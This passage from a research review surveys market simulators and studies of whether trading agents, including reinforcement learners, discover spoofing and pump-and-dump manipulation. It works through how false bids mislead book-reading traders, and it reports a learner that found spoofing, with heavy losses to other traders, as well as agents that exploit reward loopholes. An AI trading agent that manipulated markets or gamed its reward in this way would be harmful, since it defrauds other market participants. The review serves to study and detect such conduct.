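ABIDES is the best-known platform for building such populations. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) designed it for tens of thousands of agents that communicate only by messages. A central program processes the messages in order of delivery time, skipping the time between them. An order reaches the exchange after the sender's computing time plus a network delay, and both can differ between agents. Time is measured in nanoseconds, so a researcher can study what happens when a cancellation arrives too late.

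Each agent also has its own stream of random numbers, so a researcher can run the same market with and without one order. Any difference in the other agents' behaviour must then come from that order. Byrd and colleagues used this method to measure the impact of a single large purchase among 100 background agents. As the purchase grew from 30% to 190% of the volume on offer near the spread, the buyer's average profit rose from 2,633 to 12,502 dollars, which they attribute to the price rise that the buyer caused.

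The evidence for that explanation is weak. The trader only bought, so its profit is on paper. Profit per share fell from $2.14 to $1.60 as the orders grew, but it should have risen if the buying had caused a lasting price rise. Some of the profit may have come from a price rise that would have happened anyway. Comparing the price used to value the trader's shares with the price in the paired run would show how much.

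The choice of agents in ABIDES determines which kinds of manipulation can be profitable. The basic background agent compares the last trade price with a noisy observation of the historical price and trades towards its estimate of value. It therefore sells into a pump, and it ignores the order queues. A momentum agent fits a line to recent trade prices and sends a market order in the direction of the trend, so it can make a pump profitable. A false bid cannot mislead either type. It can only mislead agents that learn from the order stream, such as the heuristic belief learning agents that *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) lists among those supplied with ABIDES.

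The platform can run a separate order book for each of several stocks, but each basic background agent trades only one stock. Moving one stock's price therefore doesn't affect the others unless the researcher adds traders who link them.

*ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) gave ABIDES a standard interface for reinforcement learning. The simulation pauses whenever the learning agent is due to act, sends it a description of the market and resumes with the agent's order. In the paper's two example environments, the agent trades one stock. Only one agent learns, although a later extension, ABIDES-MARL, trains several together.

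Amrouni and colleagues report that the learner found a profitable strategy with all three random seeds in the environment where it invests for a day. They do not break down the profit by source. In the other environment, where the learner must complete a large order cheaply, they attribute occasional jumps in reward to "rare unrealistic behaviors of the synthetic market". A learner trained for longer might learn to seek out those situations.

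*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) uses ABIDES to combine recorded orders, which supply most of the activity, with simulated agents that react to the learner. Frey and colleagues object that those agents follow a rather simple momentum rule. Such a market may respond to the learner's trades but fail to respond realistically to its resting orders.

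### Models trained on order data

A generative simulator predicts the next order message from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. An exchange program executes the predicted order, and the result becomes part of the input for the next prediction. The learner's orders join the same record, so they can influence every later prediction.

*MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of this kind built at Microsoft Research Asia. The paper reports realistic market impact and proposes using the simulator for forecasting, detection, analysis and training agents. These uses do not specifically include several simultaneous learners or linked assets, so it is safest to treat MarS as a market for one learner and one asset until a test shows otherwise.

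Other generative simulators have followed. In *MarketGPT*, Wheeler and Varner (2024) found that their model still reproduced key features of order flow after the original prompt had dropped out of its context. *M3* (2026) estimates the impact of large orders executed in pieces, but leaves richer information across assets to future work.

In principle, both spoofing and trade-based manipulation can be profitable in such a market, because the model has learned what usually follows a long queue or a run of purchases. But the model has learned correlations, and many large bids in the training data came from people reacting to news that would have raised the price anyway. The model may then predict a rise after the learner's bid even if the bid alone would not have moved the price, and a learner could earn false profits from that mistake.

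Generated markets also become less realistic as they run. Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, trained a model on orders for Alphabet shares. The divergence of its output from real data grew 3.1-fold over 500 generated messages. Further training against a second network, trained to distinguish real sequences from generated ones, cut the growth to 2.3-fold. But it also made the error in the spread, which is part of the cost of every round trip, 34% worse.

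At the average message rate in the test data, 500 messages cover only about two seconds of trading, so a pump and dump that lasts several minutes would need a far longer simulation. Generation is also slow. At 26 tokens a message, 50,000 tokens a second is roughly 1,900 messages a second, while the JaxMARL-HFT speed test processed about 2.2 million recorded messages a second on different hardware.

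Bismuth and colleagues call a simulator that reproduces the price response to injected orders "the missing prerequisite" for training trading agents, which is hard to reconcile with the more confident claims made for MarS. Evidence about executed orders, such as the impact estimates in *M3*, is not enough to show that a simulator is suitable for studying spoofing, which also requires a realistic response to orders that the learner cancels.

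### What the learner can do and see

Even when a simulated market reacts to an agent's orders, the actions available to the agent may rule out manipulation. The daily investor in ABIDES-Gym can only buy 100 shares, sell 100 shares or wait, so it could learn to pump a price but not to spoof. Cheridito and Weiss's learner can post limit orders, but only to sell, so it cannot place the false bids that would benefit a seller. JaxMARL-HFT lets a market maker post on both sides, but the fixed order size prevents it from building a conspicuously long queue.

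A simulator's cancellation rules affect both the agents' incentives and what can be inferred from their cancellation rates. JaxMARL-HFT cancels unfilled orders at each step unless the new order is at the same price, and the ABIDES-Gym execution environment cancels any remaining order before it sends another. A high cancellation rate in either is therefore not evidence of what the policy learned. Mohl and colleagues suspect that automatic cancellation hurts their market maker because it keeps losing its place in the queue. A false order is least likely to be filled at the back of the queue, so the same rule would handicap honest quoting more than spoofing.

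The time between decisions determines how long a false order stays exposed. JaxMARL-HFT processes the learner's orders without delay, then the whole batch of recorded messages. The Alphabet data average 1.45 executions per 100 messages, so with 100 messages a step, an order would stand through one or two trades before the learner could cancel it. With one message a step, the learner could usually cancel before any trade. ABIDES-Gym wakes its execution agent every ten seconds by default, which is a long time to leave a false order in an active market.

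A learner also needs information that connects its order to the later price. Cheridito and Weiss give their learner the price level and queue position of each of its orders. The ABIDES-Gym execution agent observes the order imbalance but not its own resting orders, so it cannot determine how much of the imbalance it created. Memory can partly make up for this missing information. Frey and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

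A larger tick can favour spoofing over a pump and dump. As noted in the first section, order imbalance predicts prices best for stocks with a relatively large tick, which makes a false queue more persuasive. Long queues at each price also protect a false order from being filled. But a larger tick raises the minimum spread, which makes a pump and dump more expensive. A fee per traded share applies to both the purchases and the sales in a pump and dump, but not to the orders that a spoofer cancels. The reward formulas in ABIDES-Gym, JaxMARL-HFT and Cheridito and Weiss's paper contain no separate fee term, so a profit of a fraction of a tick might disappear once realistic fees are charged.

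### How the episode ends

An episode must be long enough for the whole manipulation, because a learner that earns nothing from a slow pump within 90 seconds might earn something over a day. JaxMARL-HFT's demonstration used episodes of 64 steps with 100 messages each, or about 90 seconds at the average message rate of its data. JAX-LOB used 30-minute episodes, and the ABIDES-Gym execution task lasts four hours.

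The valuation of shares held at the end matters just as much, because it can turn price impact into paper profit. ABIDES-Gym's daily investor does not have to sell, and its reward values the remaining shares at the last trade price. In the earlier example, where each share traded moves the price by one cent, buying four shares costs $40.08 and raises the price from $10.00 to $10.04. The shares are then valued at $40.16, although selling them would bring in only $40.08. A learner rewarded for the paper value therefore gains eight cents by buying the shares and keeping them.

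Forced liquidation removes that error. Cheridito and Weiss sell any remaining shares with a market order at the end, and JAX-LOB does so one minute before the end. However, the timing of this trade is predictable, and other learners could exploit it. The experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues showed that a forced final sale can also make an ordinary accumulation of shares look like a pump and dump. A penalty for unfinished trading, as in JaxMARL-HFT and ABIDES-Gym, leaves the learner some choice but makes the result depend on the size of the penalty.

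The choice of reward can also keep a study from finding profitable manipulation. One of JaxMARL-HFT's rewards for market makers reduces the credit for gains on shares already held but counts losses in full. At its strictest setting, the learner gets no reward when a price rise increases the value of its holding, so it would have little reason to pump the price even in a market where doing so earned cash. A study should therefore report cash profit after liquidation alongside the training reward.

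### Matching the simulator to the question

| Research question | Suitable environment | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How would a small trader's quotes fare against real orders? | Replay in JAX-LOB | Cannot test spoofing |
| Can price impact alone make a round trip pay? | Random order arrival | New orders may follow the learner's own quotes |
| Does spoofing pay when others read the book? | ABIDES, with and without traders who read it | The answer depends on their rules |
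| How do several learners affect one another? | JaxMARL-HFT for speed, ABIDES-MARL for reacting background traders | Recorded traders in JaxMARL-HFT do not respond |
| Can moving one asset pay through another? | ABIDES with several books and traders who connect them | Separate books alone create no link |
| Does a short manipulation still pay in more realistic order flow? | A generative model such as MarS or M3 | Test its response to cancelled orders first |

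## Adding traders who read the order book

A simulation of spoofing needs traders who can be fooled, and Cheridito and Weiss programmed theirs to follow the longer queue. The simulation is more convincing if traders read the order book because doing so is profitable, and can stop when it no longer is. Wang and Wellman (2017) built such a market in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a longer article of the same name, which adds ways for traders to protect themselves.

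### Two ways to choose a price

The market has one asset and runs for 10,000 steps. The asset's fundamental value, which is what a unit is really worth, fluctuates around 100,000 ticks. Random shocks push it away from that level, and it moves 5% of the way back at each step. At the end, every unit held pays the final fundamental value.

The market has 28 or 65 background traders, and each arrives about once every 200 steps. On arrival, a trader cancels its previous order, receives a noisy reading of the fundamental value, and is randomly assigned to buy or sell one unit. Traders also have private values, so the same unit may be worth 2,000 ticks more to one trader than to another. These differences make trade worthwhile, and the total gain from trade is called surplus.

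Unlike the random order flow in the previous section, zero-intelligence (ZI) traders have reasons to trade. They estimate what the asset will pay at the end, add their private value, and demand a random profit, for example between 0 and 1,000 ticks. Some versions accept the best price on the other side if it already gives them a large enough share of that profit. ZI traders look at nothing else in the book, so a long queue just behind the best bid doesn't affect them.

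Heuristic belief learning (HBL) traders value the asset in the same way, but they use recent orders to estimate the chance that a price will be accepted. They learn only in the sense that they update counts by a fixed rule, and nothing adjusts that rule to raise their profit. For a buyer considering a bid at price $P$, the estimated chance is

$$f(P) = \frac{TBL(P) + AL(P)}{TBL(P) + AL(P) + RBG(P)}$$

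$TBL(P)$ counts bids at $P$ or lower that traded, and $AL(P)$ counts sell orders at $P$ or lower. Both suggest that a bid at $P$ would succeed. $RBG(P)$ counts rejected bids at $P$ or higher, which suggest that it would fail. The counts cover the period of the last two to eight trades, depending on the version. A bid that is still waiting counts as partly rejected, with a weight of a tenth of a rejection after 20 steps and a full rejection after 200.

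The buyer then chooses the price that maximises $(v - P)\,f(P)$, where $v$ is what the unit is worth to that buyer.

### How a false bid changes the estimate

Suppose a unit is worth 10.03 dollars to an HBL buyer who remembers the last five trades. Two were at 9.98, two at 9.99 and one at 10.00, and in each a sell order met a bid at the same price. Six other bids failed, with four at 9.98, one at 9.99 and one at 10.00.

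A spoofer now places a bid for 200 units at 9.99, one tick behind the best bid. If the trader counts units, it treats this bid as 20 rejected bids after 20 steps.

| Bid | Evidence for acceptance | Rejected, before | Chance, before | Expected gain, before (cents) | Rejected, after | Chance, after | Expected gain, after (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.98 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 26 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
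| 9.99 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 22 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| 10.00 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.73 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| 10.01 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The buyer would have offered 9.99 before the false bid, but now offers 10.00 because the 20 apparent rejections make every price up to 9.99 seem hopeless. This new bid is real, and it enters the records that other HBL traders use. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism in a similar market.

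The false bid changes the buyer's estimate of the chance that an order will be accepted, not its estimate of what the asset is worth. Wang and colleagues write that HBL traders come to believe the asset should be worth more, but in their equations a trader's valuation depends only on its own observations and private value. There is also little to learn about the final value for most of the period. The asset's value moves 5% of the way back toward 100,000 each step, so less than 1% of any gap remains after 100 steps, and until near the end every trader's best estimate of the final payment is close to 100,000. The victims in this model misjudge how much they have to pay to trade, a narrower mistake than inferring good news about the asset from a long queue of bids.

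The mistake also starts with buyers. The formula for sellers mirrors the one for buyers, and a false bid at 9.99 raises a seller's estimated chance of selling only at prices of 9.99 or lower. Sellers ask for more once misled buyers have placed real bids at higher prices.

### The scripted spoofer

The spoofer in these studies follows a script. From step 1,000, it keeps a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and replaces it whenever the best bid moves. This order is far larger than the volume otherwise waiting on each side of the book, which averages 12 units in markets with 28 traders and 30 units in markets with 65.

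The spoofer also takes no risk, because its false bids never trade. Background traders send orders for one unit, so they always trade with the better bid ahead of the spoofer's, and the model lets the spoofer replace its order before anyone else arrives.

Wang and Wellman compared paired runs that differed only in the false bids. Prices rose in every market that contained HBL traders. The rise was larger with 28 traders than with 65, but even with 28 the plotted averages stay within about 40 ticks, or 0.04% of the price. The rise tended to grow over time where HBL traders outnumbered ZI traders, because the HBL traders confirmed one another's inflated bids, and it faded where ZI traders were the majority.

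To measure profit, the researchers had the spoofer buy one unit at a price below 100,000, spoof for 1,000 steps and then sell the unit above 100,000. A second version made the same trades but waited instead of spoofing. With 28 traders, the average profit was 206.1 ticks with spoofing and 201.8 without. With 65 traders, the averages were 50.5 and 46.3. The increases were statistically significant, but spoofing added only about four ticks to a trade that was already profitable.

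In the 2021 article, the spoofer could trade more units against 64 background traders. Spoofing raised its profit in three representative markets from 483 to 525, from 295 to 356 and from 253 to 295, increases of 9–21%.

### Finding out who reads the book

These profits depend on the number of HBL traders, and a researcher could produce almost any result by choosing that number. Wang and Wellman instead used empirical game-theoretic analysis, with seven versions of ZI and four of HBL as the available strategies. They simulated many combinations of these strategies, about 20,000 times each, and recorded each strategy's average surplus in each combination. They then used these averages to search for an equilibrium, a mix in which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy.

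28 traders choosing among 11 strategies can form about 473 million combinations, far too many to simulate. The researchers therefore approximated the market with a four-player game, which has 1,001 combinations. To estimate what one trader earns from a strategy, they simulated all 28 traders but divided the other 27 evenly among the strategies of the other three players. They reduced the market with 65 traders to five players in the same way.

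They repeated the search with the spoofer present. The table gives the percentage of HBL traders in each equilibrium, as reported in the 2021 article. Where a cell has several numbers, the search found several equilibria. Shocks are the random changes in fundamental value, and noise is the error in traders' readings of it.

| Shocks, noise | 28 traders, no spoofer | 28 traders, spoofer | 65 traders, no spoofer | 65 traders, spoofer |
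|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 88, 98 | 78 | 71, 73, 95 | 70, 70 |
| Low, medium | 100 | 91 | 83, 79 | 80 |
| Low, high | 100 | 87 | 94 | 80, 74 |
| Medium, low | 58, 0 | 0 | 57 | 41, 50 |
| Medium, medium | 62, 43, 0 | 34, 24, 0 | 56, 56 | 52 |
| Medium, high | 100 | 81 | 86 | 75, 76 |
| High, low | 0, 0 | 0 | 37 | 29, 0 |
| High, medium | 0 | 0 | 37, 32 | 0 |
| High, high | 87 | 97 | 89 | 71 |

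Sixteen of the 18 markets have an equilibrium in which some traders read the order book when there is no spoofer, and 14 do when there is one. Spoofing usually lowers the share of these HBL traders, but seldom to zero, because the book is still worth reading when some of its orders are false. Reading the book is most common where traders' own information is poor and least common where values change quickly, because old orders are then a bad guide to current values.

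The equilibria are provisional because a strategy outside the list might do better than any on it, and the search may have missed other equilibria. The spoofer also follows the same script in every market, so it cannot respond to the traders.

### Prices and welfare

Background traders generally earn a larger surplus when they can read the order book. With 28 traders, low shocks and low noise, they earn about 18,200 when HBL is available and 16,929 when only ZI is allowed, out of a possible 18,389. One exception is the market with 65 traders, low shocks and high noise, where surplus is slightly higher in the equilibria with ZI alone.

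Wang and Wellman measure price discovery by the root-mean-square gap between transaction prices and the estimated final value. Without spoofing, the plotted gaps lie between 120 and 200 ticks for 28 traders and between 90 and 170 ticks for 65 traders. The gaps are generally smaller when HBL is available. Wang and Wellman report that spoofing significantly widens the gap but do not state by how much.

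When background traders keep their strategies, HBL traders together lose an average of 184 ticks of surplus to the false bids with 28 traders and 238 with 65. ZI traders gain 19 and 40, since they can sell to buyers who bid too much. The spoofer in this test never trades, so every payment goes from one background trader to another and cancels out of the total. The net losses of 165 and 198 must therefore come from worthwhile trades that did not happen or trades that matched the wrong buyers and sellers.

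When traders can change strategy, spoofing usually reduces total surplus by less than 1% if some of them still read the book, but by much more if they all stop. With 65 traders, high shocks and medium noise, the HBL share falls from 37% or 32% to zero, and total surplus falls from 42,383 or 42,144 to 40,091, or about 5%. Spoofing in this model therefore does the most harm by leading traders to abandon useful information, although ignoring the book also protects them from the spoofer.

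In two markets with 65 traders and high noise, total surplus was slightly higher with the spoofer present. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

### What protection costs the traders

An exchange could hide part of the book from everyone, but traders can also protect themselves. Wang and colleagues tested two changes to HBL in markets with 64 traders. The first ignores all orders at one chosen price level. The second reads the whole book but adjusts the price HBL selects by a random amount, to correct for bias in the estimates.

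HBL traders lose almost no surplus by ignoring the second-best price level. In the three representative markets, their average surplus without spoofing was 658, 655 and 649, and ignoring that level left it unchanged to the nearest tick. Ignoring the best prices lowered it by 8 to 10 ticks, because those prices carry the most useful information. A spoofer who places orders one tick behind the best bid is at the second level, so HBL traders can ignore those orders with almost no loss.

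The spoofer could move its false bid from behind the best bid to behind the second-best bid, but the false bid would then be less effective. Against traders who read the whole book, it added 11 to 17 ticks to the spoofer's profit when placed behind the second-best bid, compared with 42 to 61 behind the best bid.

The random adjustment helped for a different reason, by offsetting the tendency of ordinary HBL traders to demand too good a price. These traders treat each order as their last chance to trade. The useful adjustments made buyers bid higher and sellers ask for less, by up to 10, 20 or 40 ticks, which produced more trades and more surplus even without a spoofer.

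The table shows total background surplus in the best equilibrium found for each set of available strategies. Each value is the midpoint of the reported confidence interval, rounded to the nearest ten. The first number in each pair is without spoofing and the second is with it.

| HBL versions available | Low shocks, high noise | Medium shocks, medium noise | High shocks, low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
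| Standard | 42,100 / 41,690 | 41,900 / 41,790 | 41,780 / 41,550 |
| Standard, or ignoring one level | 42,100 / 42,120 | 41,900 / 41,900 | 41,780 / 41,780 |
| Standard, or adjusting the price | 42,600 / 42,570 | 42,310 / 42,130 | 42,200 / 41,840 |
| All of these, and both changes together | 42,600 / 42,600 | 42,310 / 42,320 | 41,970 / 41,880 |

When traders ignore a price level in the order book, manipulation no longer harms them in any of the three markets. Adjusting the price of their orders instead raises surplus but leaves them vulnerable to manipulation in the second and third markets. Combining the two gives most of the benefit of each.

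These are the best equilibria, and traders may not reach them. For all three markets, the article also lists equilibria under spoofing in which every HBL trader uses the unprotected version, even though protection is available. With low shocks and high noise, one of these has a surplus of about 41,690, compared with 42,120 when everyone ignores the false bids. A trader that adopts protection alone probably gains little, because its lower bids must still compete with everyone else's inflated bids. Traders may therefore leave protection unused, even if it has little downside, unless many adopt it together.

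Wang and Wellman had suggested another remedy, giving recent orders more weight. They report from preliminary trials that this can reduce the effect of spoofing, and attribute this to newly cancelled false bids counting as more rejections. The remedy may work, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula, because in the example above the extra rejections made the buyer bid more.

### A market maker in the way

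Gu and colleagues fixed the background population at 12 ZI and 12 HBL traders and added a market maker, which quotes a ladder of prices on each side of the estimated final value. They varied the spread between the two ladders and the interval, in ticks, between neighbouring rungs. A narrow spread and a small interval make the market liquid, meaning that traders can buy and sell large amounts quickly and cheaply.

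The researchers compared three spoofers, each of which places the same false bid for 200 units and a real order to sell one unit. The baseline spoofer asks one tick more than the estimated final value. The tuned spoofer uses the best fixed markup found by trying values up to 200 ticks. The learned spoofer uses reinforcement learning to choose a markup each time it arrives. It must always spoof, so its success is not evidence that a learner would discover spoofing.

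All three made a profit in all nine markets. The tuned and learned spoofers earned much more than the baseline, especially in illiquid markets, where false bids moved the price most. Gu and colleagues plot the profits without giving exact figures, but they report the best markup for the tuned spoofer and how much its profit rose when it arrived about every 50 steps instead of every 167.

| Spread | Interval | Best markup (ticks) | Extra profit from arriving faster |
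|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 34.5% |
| 16 | 50 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 20.6% |
| 64 | 10 | 40 | 32.7% |
| 64 | 50 | 80 | 21.1% |
| 64 | 100 | 110 | 16.4% |
| 256 | 10 | 100 | 14.2% |
| 256 | 50 | 110 | 18.7% |
| 256 | 100 | 140 | 12.6% |

The spoofer does best by selling often at a small markup in the most liquid market, and less often at a larger markup in the least liquid one. Gu and colleagues suggest that a liquidity threshold separates the two approaches. Their main evidence is a jump in the number of units sold, but the best markups rise fairly steadily as liquidity falls, and nine markets are too few to locate a threshold.

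The market maker protects traders in two ways. Its sell orders often undercut the spoofer's, so a buyer who bids too much trades with the market maker first. Those orders also raise buyers' estimates of the chance that a low bid will succeed. If the buyer in the earlier example had also seen 60 units offered at 9.99 before the best bid rose, the estimated chance at that price would be 0.76 instead of 0.27, and 9.99 would again be the buyer's best choice. This protection relies on the market maker knowing the current fundamental value without inferring it from the order book. A market maker that learned prices from the queues could also be misled by the spoofer.

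Speed matters partly because false bids can trade in this version. When a spoofer arrives infrequently, its bids stay exposed for longer and more of them execute, particularly in illiquid markets. The spoofer did not face this risk in the earlier studies, where it replaced its bids instantly.

The spoofer's profits don't isolate what spoofing earns, because some may come from its real sell orders. Gu and colleagues compare the background traders' results with and without a spoofer, but they do not test a seller who posts the same real orders and no false bid. Wang and Wellman's comparison suggests that such a seller could earn a good deal. The baseline spoofer's low-priced sell orders outweighed its false bids, so the price fell after it arrived, and HBL traders generally gained from its presence. Because the spoofer is meant only to sell, it also usually ends the period owing units, which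 it settles at the fundamental value. In a real market it would have to buy them back, possibly at prices it had helped to raise.

### Fixed victims and adapting victims

In these studies, traders who respond to the order book seem to create the opportunity to spoof. The scripted false bids cannot affect a market with only ZI traders, but they raise prices in every market with HBL traders. Traders who can adapt seem to remove much of this opportunity. Some stop reading the book, and others keep reading it but ignore the level where false bids usually appear.

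The first reading is well supported within the model, since the traders' formulas nearly guarantee it. The second has weaker support. In the tests of protection, traders could choose their strategy, but the spoofer stayed just behind the best bid and could not respond to them. Separate tests of other price levels suggest that the spoofer could move one level back and still keep about a quarter of its extra profit. It might keep more if it were free to vary the size, level and timing of its orders. The equilibria without protection also show that traders may fail to adapt even when they could.

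HBL traders whose strategy stays fixed throughout training go on losing money to the same false bid, so a learner can probably make a larger and steadier profit from them than from traders who can switch strategies. To see how much profit remains once traders can switch, the researcher can recalculate the equilibrium with the trained policy present and measure the policy's profit again. Even against fixed traders, the gain may be small, and four extra ticks on a trade that already earns 200 are easy to miss amid the noise of training.

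## Training one agent that can place and cancel orders

In the studies above, the researchers scripted the false bids. Even the spoofer that Gu and colleagues trained had to spoof, and learned only what price to ask for its real orders. An agent that only maximises profit has to work out the steps of the manipulation itself. How hard that is depends on how much of the manipulation the researcher has already built into the agent's actions.

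### Manipulation as a single action

Of these studies, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) builds in the most assumptions. Its trader aims to increase its holdings of two futures contracts in a rising market. The possible portfolios are squares on a grid of two rows and three columns, with the target in the top right corner. One square is blocked to represent a lack of sellers. An honest action buys or sells one contract and moves the trader one square. A manipulative action makes the same move but also shifts the blocked square to the other row. The model has no order book and no other traders, so the effect of a false order is an assumption.

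From the top left square, the honest route to the target takes four steps and the manipulative route takes two. Every step carries the same one-unit penalty, so manipulation is the better choice. The researchers found this by value iteration, which calculates the best action in every state from known transitions and rewards, without trial and error. In several other squares, honest and manipulative actions tie because they make the same progress for the same penalty, so those squares are no evidence that manipulation is better.

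Raising the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53 units made honest trading optimal everywhere. One can reproduce this figure by assuming that the target gives a reward of one unit at every later step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, those rewards are worth 20 units on arrival. The honest four-step route is then worth 12.58 units, and the manipulative two-step route is worth 17.10 units minus the cost of manipulating. Honest trading is therefore optimal once that cost exceeds 4.52 units.

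The necessary fine therefore depends on how much the trader gains by arriving two steps early on this particular grid. It is also enough only if the regulator catches every offence. If the regulator caught one offence in ten, deterring a risk-neutral trader would take a fine of about 35 units on top of the ordinary cost.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also tested unreliable manipulation, which shifted the blocked square only half or a tenth of the time. Manipulating was still among the optimal actions in some squares, partly because of the same ties. They found a similar pattern for pinging, in which a trader places orders inside the spread and cancels them almost instantly to detect hidden orders. The model is useful for studying how a given incentive would affect a trader who already knows how to manipulate, but it cannot show that a program would discover how to do so.

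### Elementary actions in a market with readers

Byrd let the learner discover this for itself. His market, built on ABIDES, has 500 zero-intelligence traders and 500 value traders, who compare the market price with a private valuation. It also has 10 imbalance traders, who read the order book to predict short-term price moves. Messages from the imbalance traders take 21 to 399 microseconds to reach the exchange, while the learner's take 33 nanoseconds.

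The learner describes its situation by up to seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it owns shares, whether the price looks cheap, whether its profit target is within reach and whether it has unfilled orders. It has six actions:

- buy a set quantity at the available price
- bid for shares slightly below the current price
- cancel its open orders and place new bids
- cancel its open orders
- sell everything it owns
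- do nothing

The agent's reward is the gain or loss in dollars that it realises when it sells, minus a small cost for each request to the exchange. A bid that never trades therefore earns nothing itself and can increase the reward only through later sales.

None of these actions is manipulative in isolation, but Byrd specified much of the strategy's detail in advance. He fixed the size of the bids and their distance from the best price, and included an action that refreshes them in one step. Before training, he confirmed that a hand-written spoofing policy could make money with the same conditions and actions. The agent then had to find a profitable sequence, already known to exist, using a table of at most 768 entries (128 states by 6 actions).

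Each learner trained for 10 simulated days and then traded for another 10, and Byrd repeated this with 10 random seeds. The table gives mean daily profit in dollars per trader.

| Experimental trader | Its own profit | Nine slower imbalance traders | Fastest imbalance trader | Value traders | Zero-intelligence traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 | −30 | 55 |
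| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| Unconstrained, bids of 750 shares | 23,644 | −118,565 | 63,851 | 466 | 1,493 |
| Unconstrained, 1,000 shares | 100,450 | −293,520 | 20,455 | 1,223 | 3,818 |
| Unconstrained, 1,250 shares | 119,480 | −499,619 | −73,265 | 1,875 | 7,025 |
| Unconstrained, 1,500 shares | 120,997 | −546,697 | −101,012 | 2,068 | 7,732 |
| Unconstrained, 2,000 shares | 96,195 | −614,292 | −143,260 | 2,523 | 8,627 |
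| Unconstrained, 2,500 shares | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

With bids of 1,500 shares, the unconstrained learner earned about 300 times as much as the learner that could only buy, sell or wait. At every bid size except 750 shares, it also outperformed the hand-written spoofing policy, which earned $48,627.

### Was it spoofing?

Byrd answered this with a neural network detector, which he also used to steer later agents away from spoofing. The detector takes 20 consecutive actions by one trader and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Byrd trained it on simulated examples from a hand-written spoofer and from the other traders. The unconstrained learner's mean score across all bid sizes was 0.755, compared with 0.842 for the hand-written spoofing policy and nearly zero for the honest policy and the restricted learner.

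The detector uses only the type of each action (order or cancellation) and its side (buy or sell). On test data it made 37 errors in about 522,000 sequences. A version that used only the pattern of orders and cancellations, without the side, still made only 574 errors. The spoofer was evidently easy to identify in this market, because the background traders include no market makers that constantly revise their quotes. An honest trader who cancels often might also score high, so the score of 0.755 shows mainly that the learner's activity resembled the scripted spoofer's.

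The distribution of losses is better evidence, because the imbalance traders are the only ones who react to queues and the only group that loses heavily when the learner can post and cancel bids. Comparing the two learners doesn't isolate the effect of false bids, since the restricted one lacks three actions, including honest passive buying. Hiding the unconstrained learner's bids from the imbalance traders, and changing nothing else, would settle whether they lose because they react to those bids, but Byrd does not report such a test.

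### Who gains from the false bids

Trading in this market only moves money between participants, so the averages in the table, each multiplied by the number of traders of that type, sum to nearly zero. With bids of 1,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lose about 5.0 million dollars a day. The learner receives 0.12 million of this, or 2.4%. About 1.0 million goes to the value traders and 3.9 million to the zero-intelligence traders, who happen to be trading while prices are wrong.

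A search for manipulators among the most profitable traders could miss the learner. When the learner placed bids of 750 shares, the fastest imbalance trader earned 2.7 times as much as it did. As the bids grew larger, the victims' losses kept rising even after the learner's profit began to fall. Byrd suspects that the learner's rare but very large losses occurred when its false bids traded by accident.

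The size of the profit depends on the victims never adapting. The nine slower imbalance traders in Byrd's market cannot abandon the rule that the learner exploits. Each loses about 1,776 dollars a day even when the learner cannot post or cancel bids, and keeps following the rule when the loss grows 300-fold. In the markets that Wang and Wellman studied, traders could choose their strategy, so such a rule would probably disappear. Spoofing there added about four ticks to a trade that already earned 200. Byrd's experiment shows that an ordinary learner can find spoofing when it is enormously profitable, but not whether it would find a gain of four ticks.

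Trend followers similarly make manipulation possible through real trades. Mizuta (2020), in *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful candidate strategies and produces new ones by combining and randomly altering them. The search produced a trading pattern that raised the price by prompting trend followers to buy.

### When spoofing is the best policy for a market maker

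In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas derive conditions under which the best policy includes spoofing. Any algorithm that finds the best policy under those conditions will therefore spoof, whereas a training run shows only what one learner did in one market.

The market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model observes its inventory (the number of units it holds or owes) and the state of the book. The book is buy-heavy when the volume at the best bid is more than twice the volume at the best ask, sell-heavy in the opposite case, and otherwise neutral. At each step, the market maker can post a limit order for one unit, post a large limit order that it cancels before the next step, send a market order or wait. Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing when the market maker posts a large order on one side and then a limit order on the other side at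 the next step.

The reward at each step is

$$r = \Delta W - \alpha q^2$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in wealth, with the inventory valued at the midprice, and $q$ is the inventory after the action. The parameter $\alpha$ measures aversion to inventory risk. A limit order that trades earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread.

The model assumes that a large order always tips the book to its own side by the next step, because other traders respond with a delay. It also assumes that at most one unit of the large order can trade. A small bid and a large bid therefore have the same chance of trading and the same immediate reward, so the market maker can only prefer the large one for its effect on the book. The one-unit limit also removes the added risk of posting false volume, since on a real exchange a big seller could fill far more than one unit.

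Let $p^a$ be the chance that a limit order to sell trades within one step, and $p^b$ the chance for a limit order to buy. The main theorem requires that sell orders trade more often as the book becomes more buy-heavy, and buy orders more often as it becomes more sell-heavy. It also requires

$$p^b_{\text{buy-heavy}} < p^a_{\text{buy-heavy}}, \qquad p^a_{\text{sell-heavy}} < p^b_{\text{sell-heavy}}$$

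If these conditions hold, the best policy spoofs for some values of $\alpha$. It spoofs when the market maker holds units and the book is sell-heavy, and when the market maker owes units and the book is buy-heavy. When the book is neutral, it spoofs in one of the two positions, either holding or owing units.

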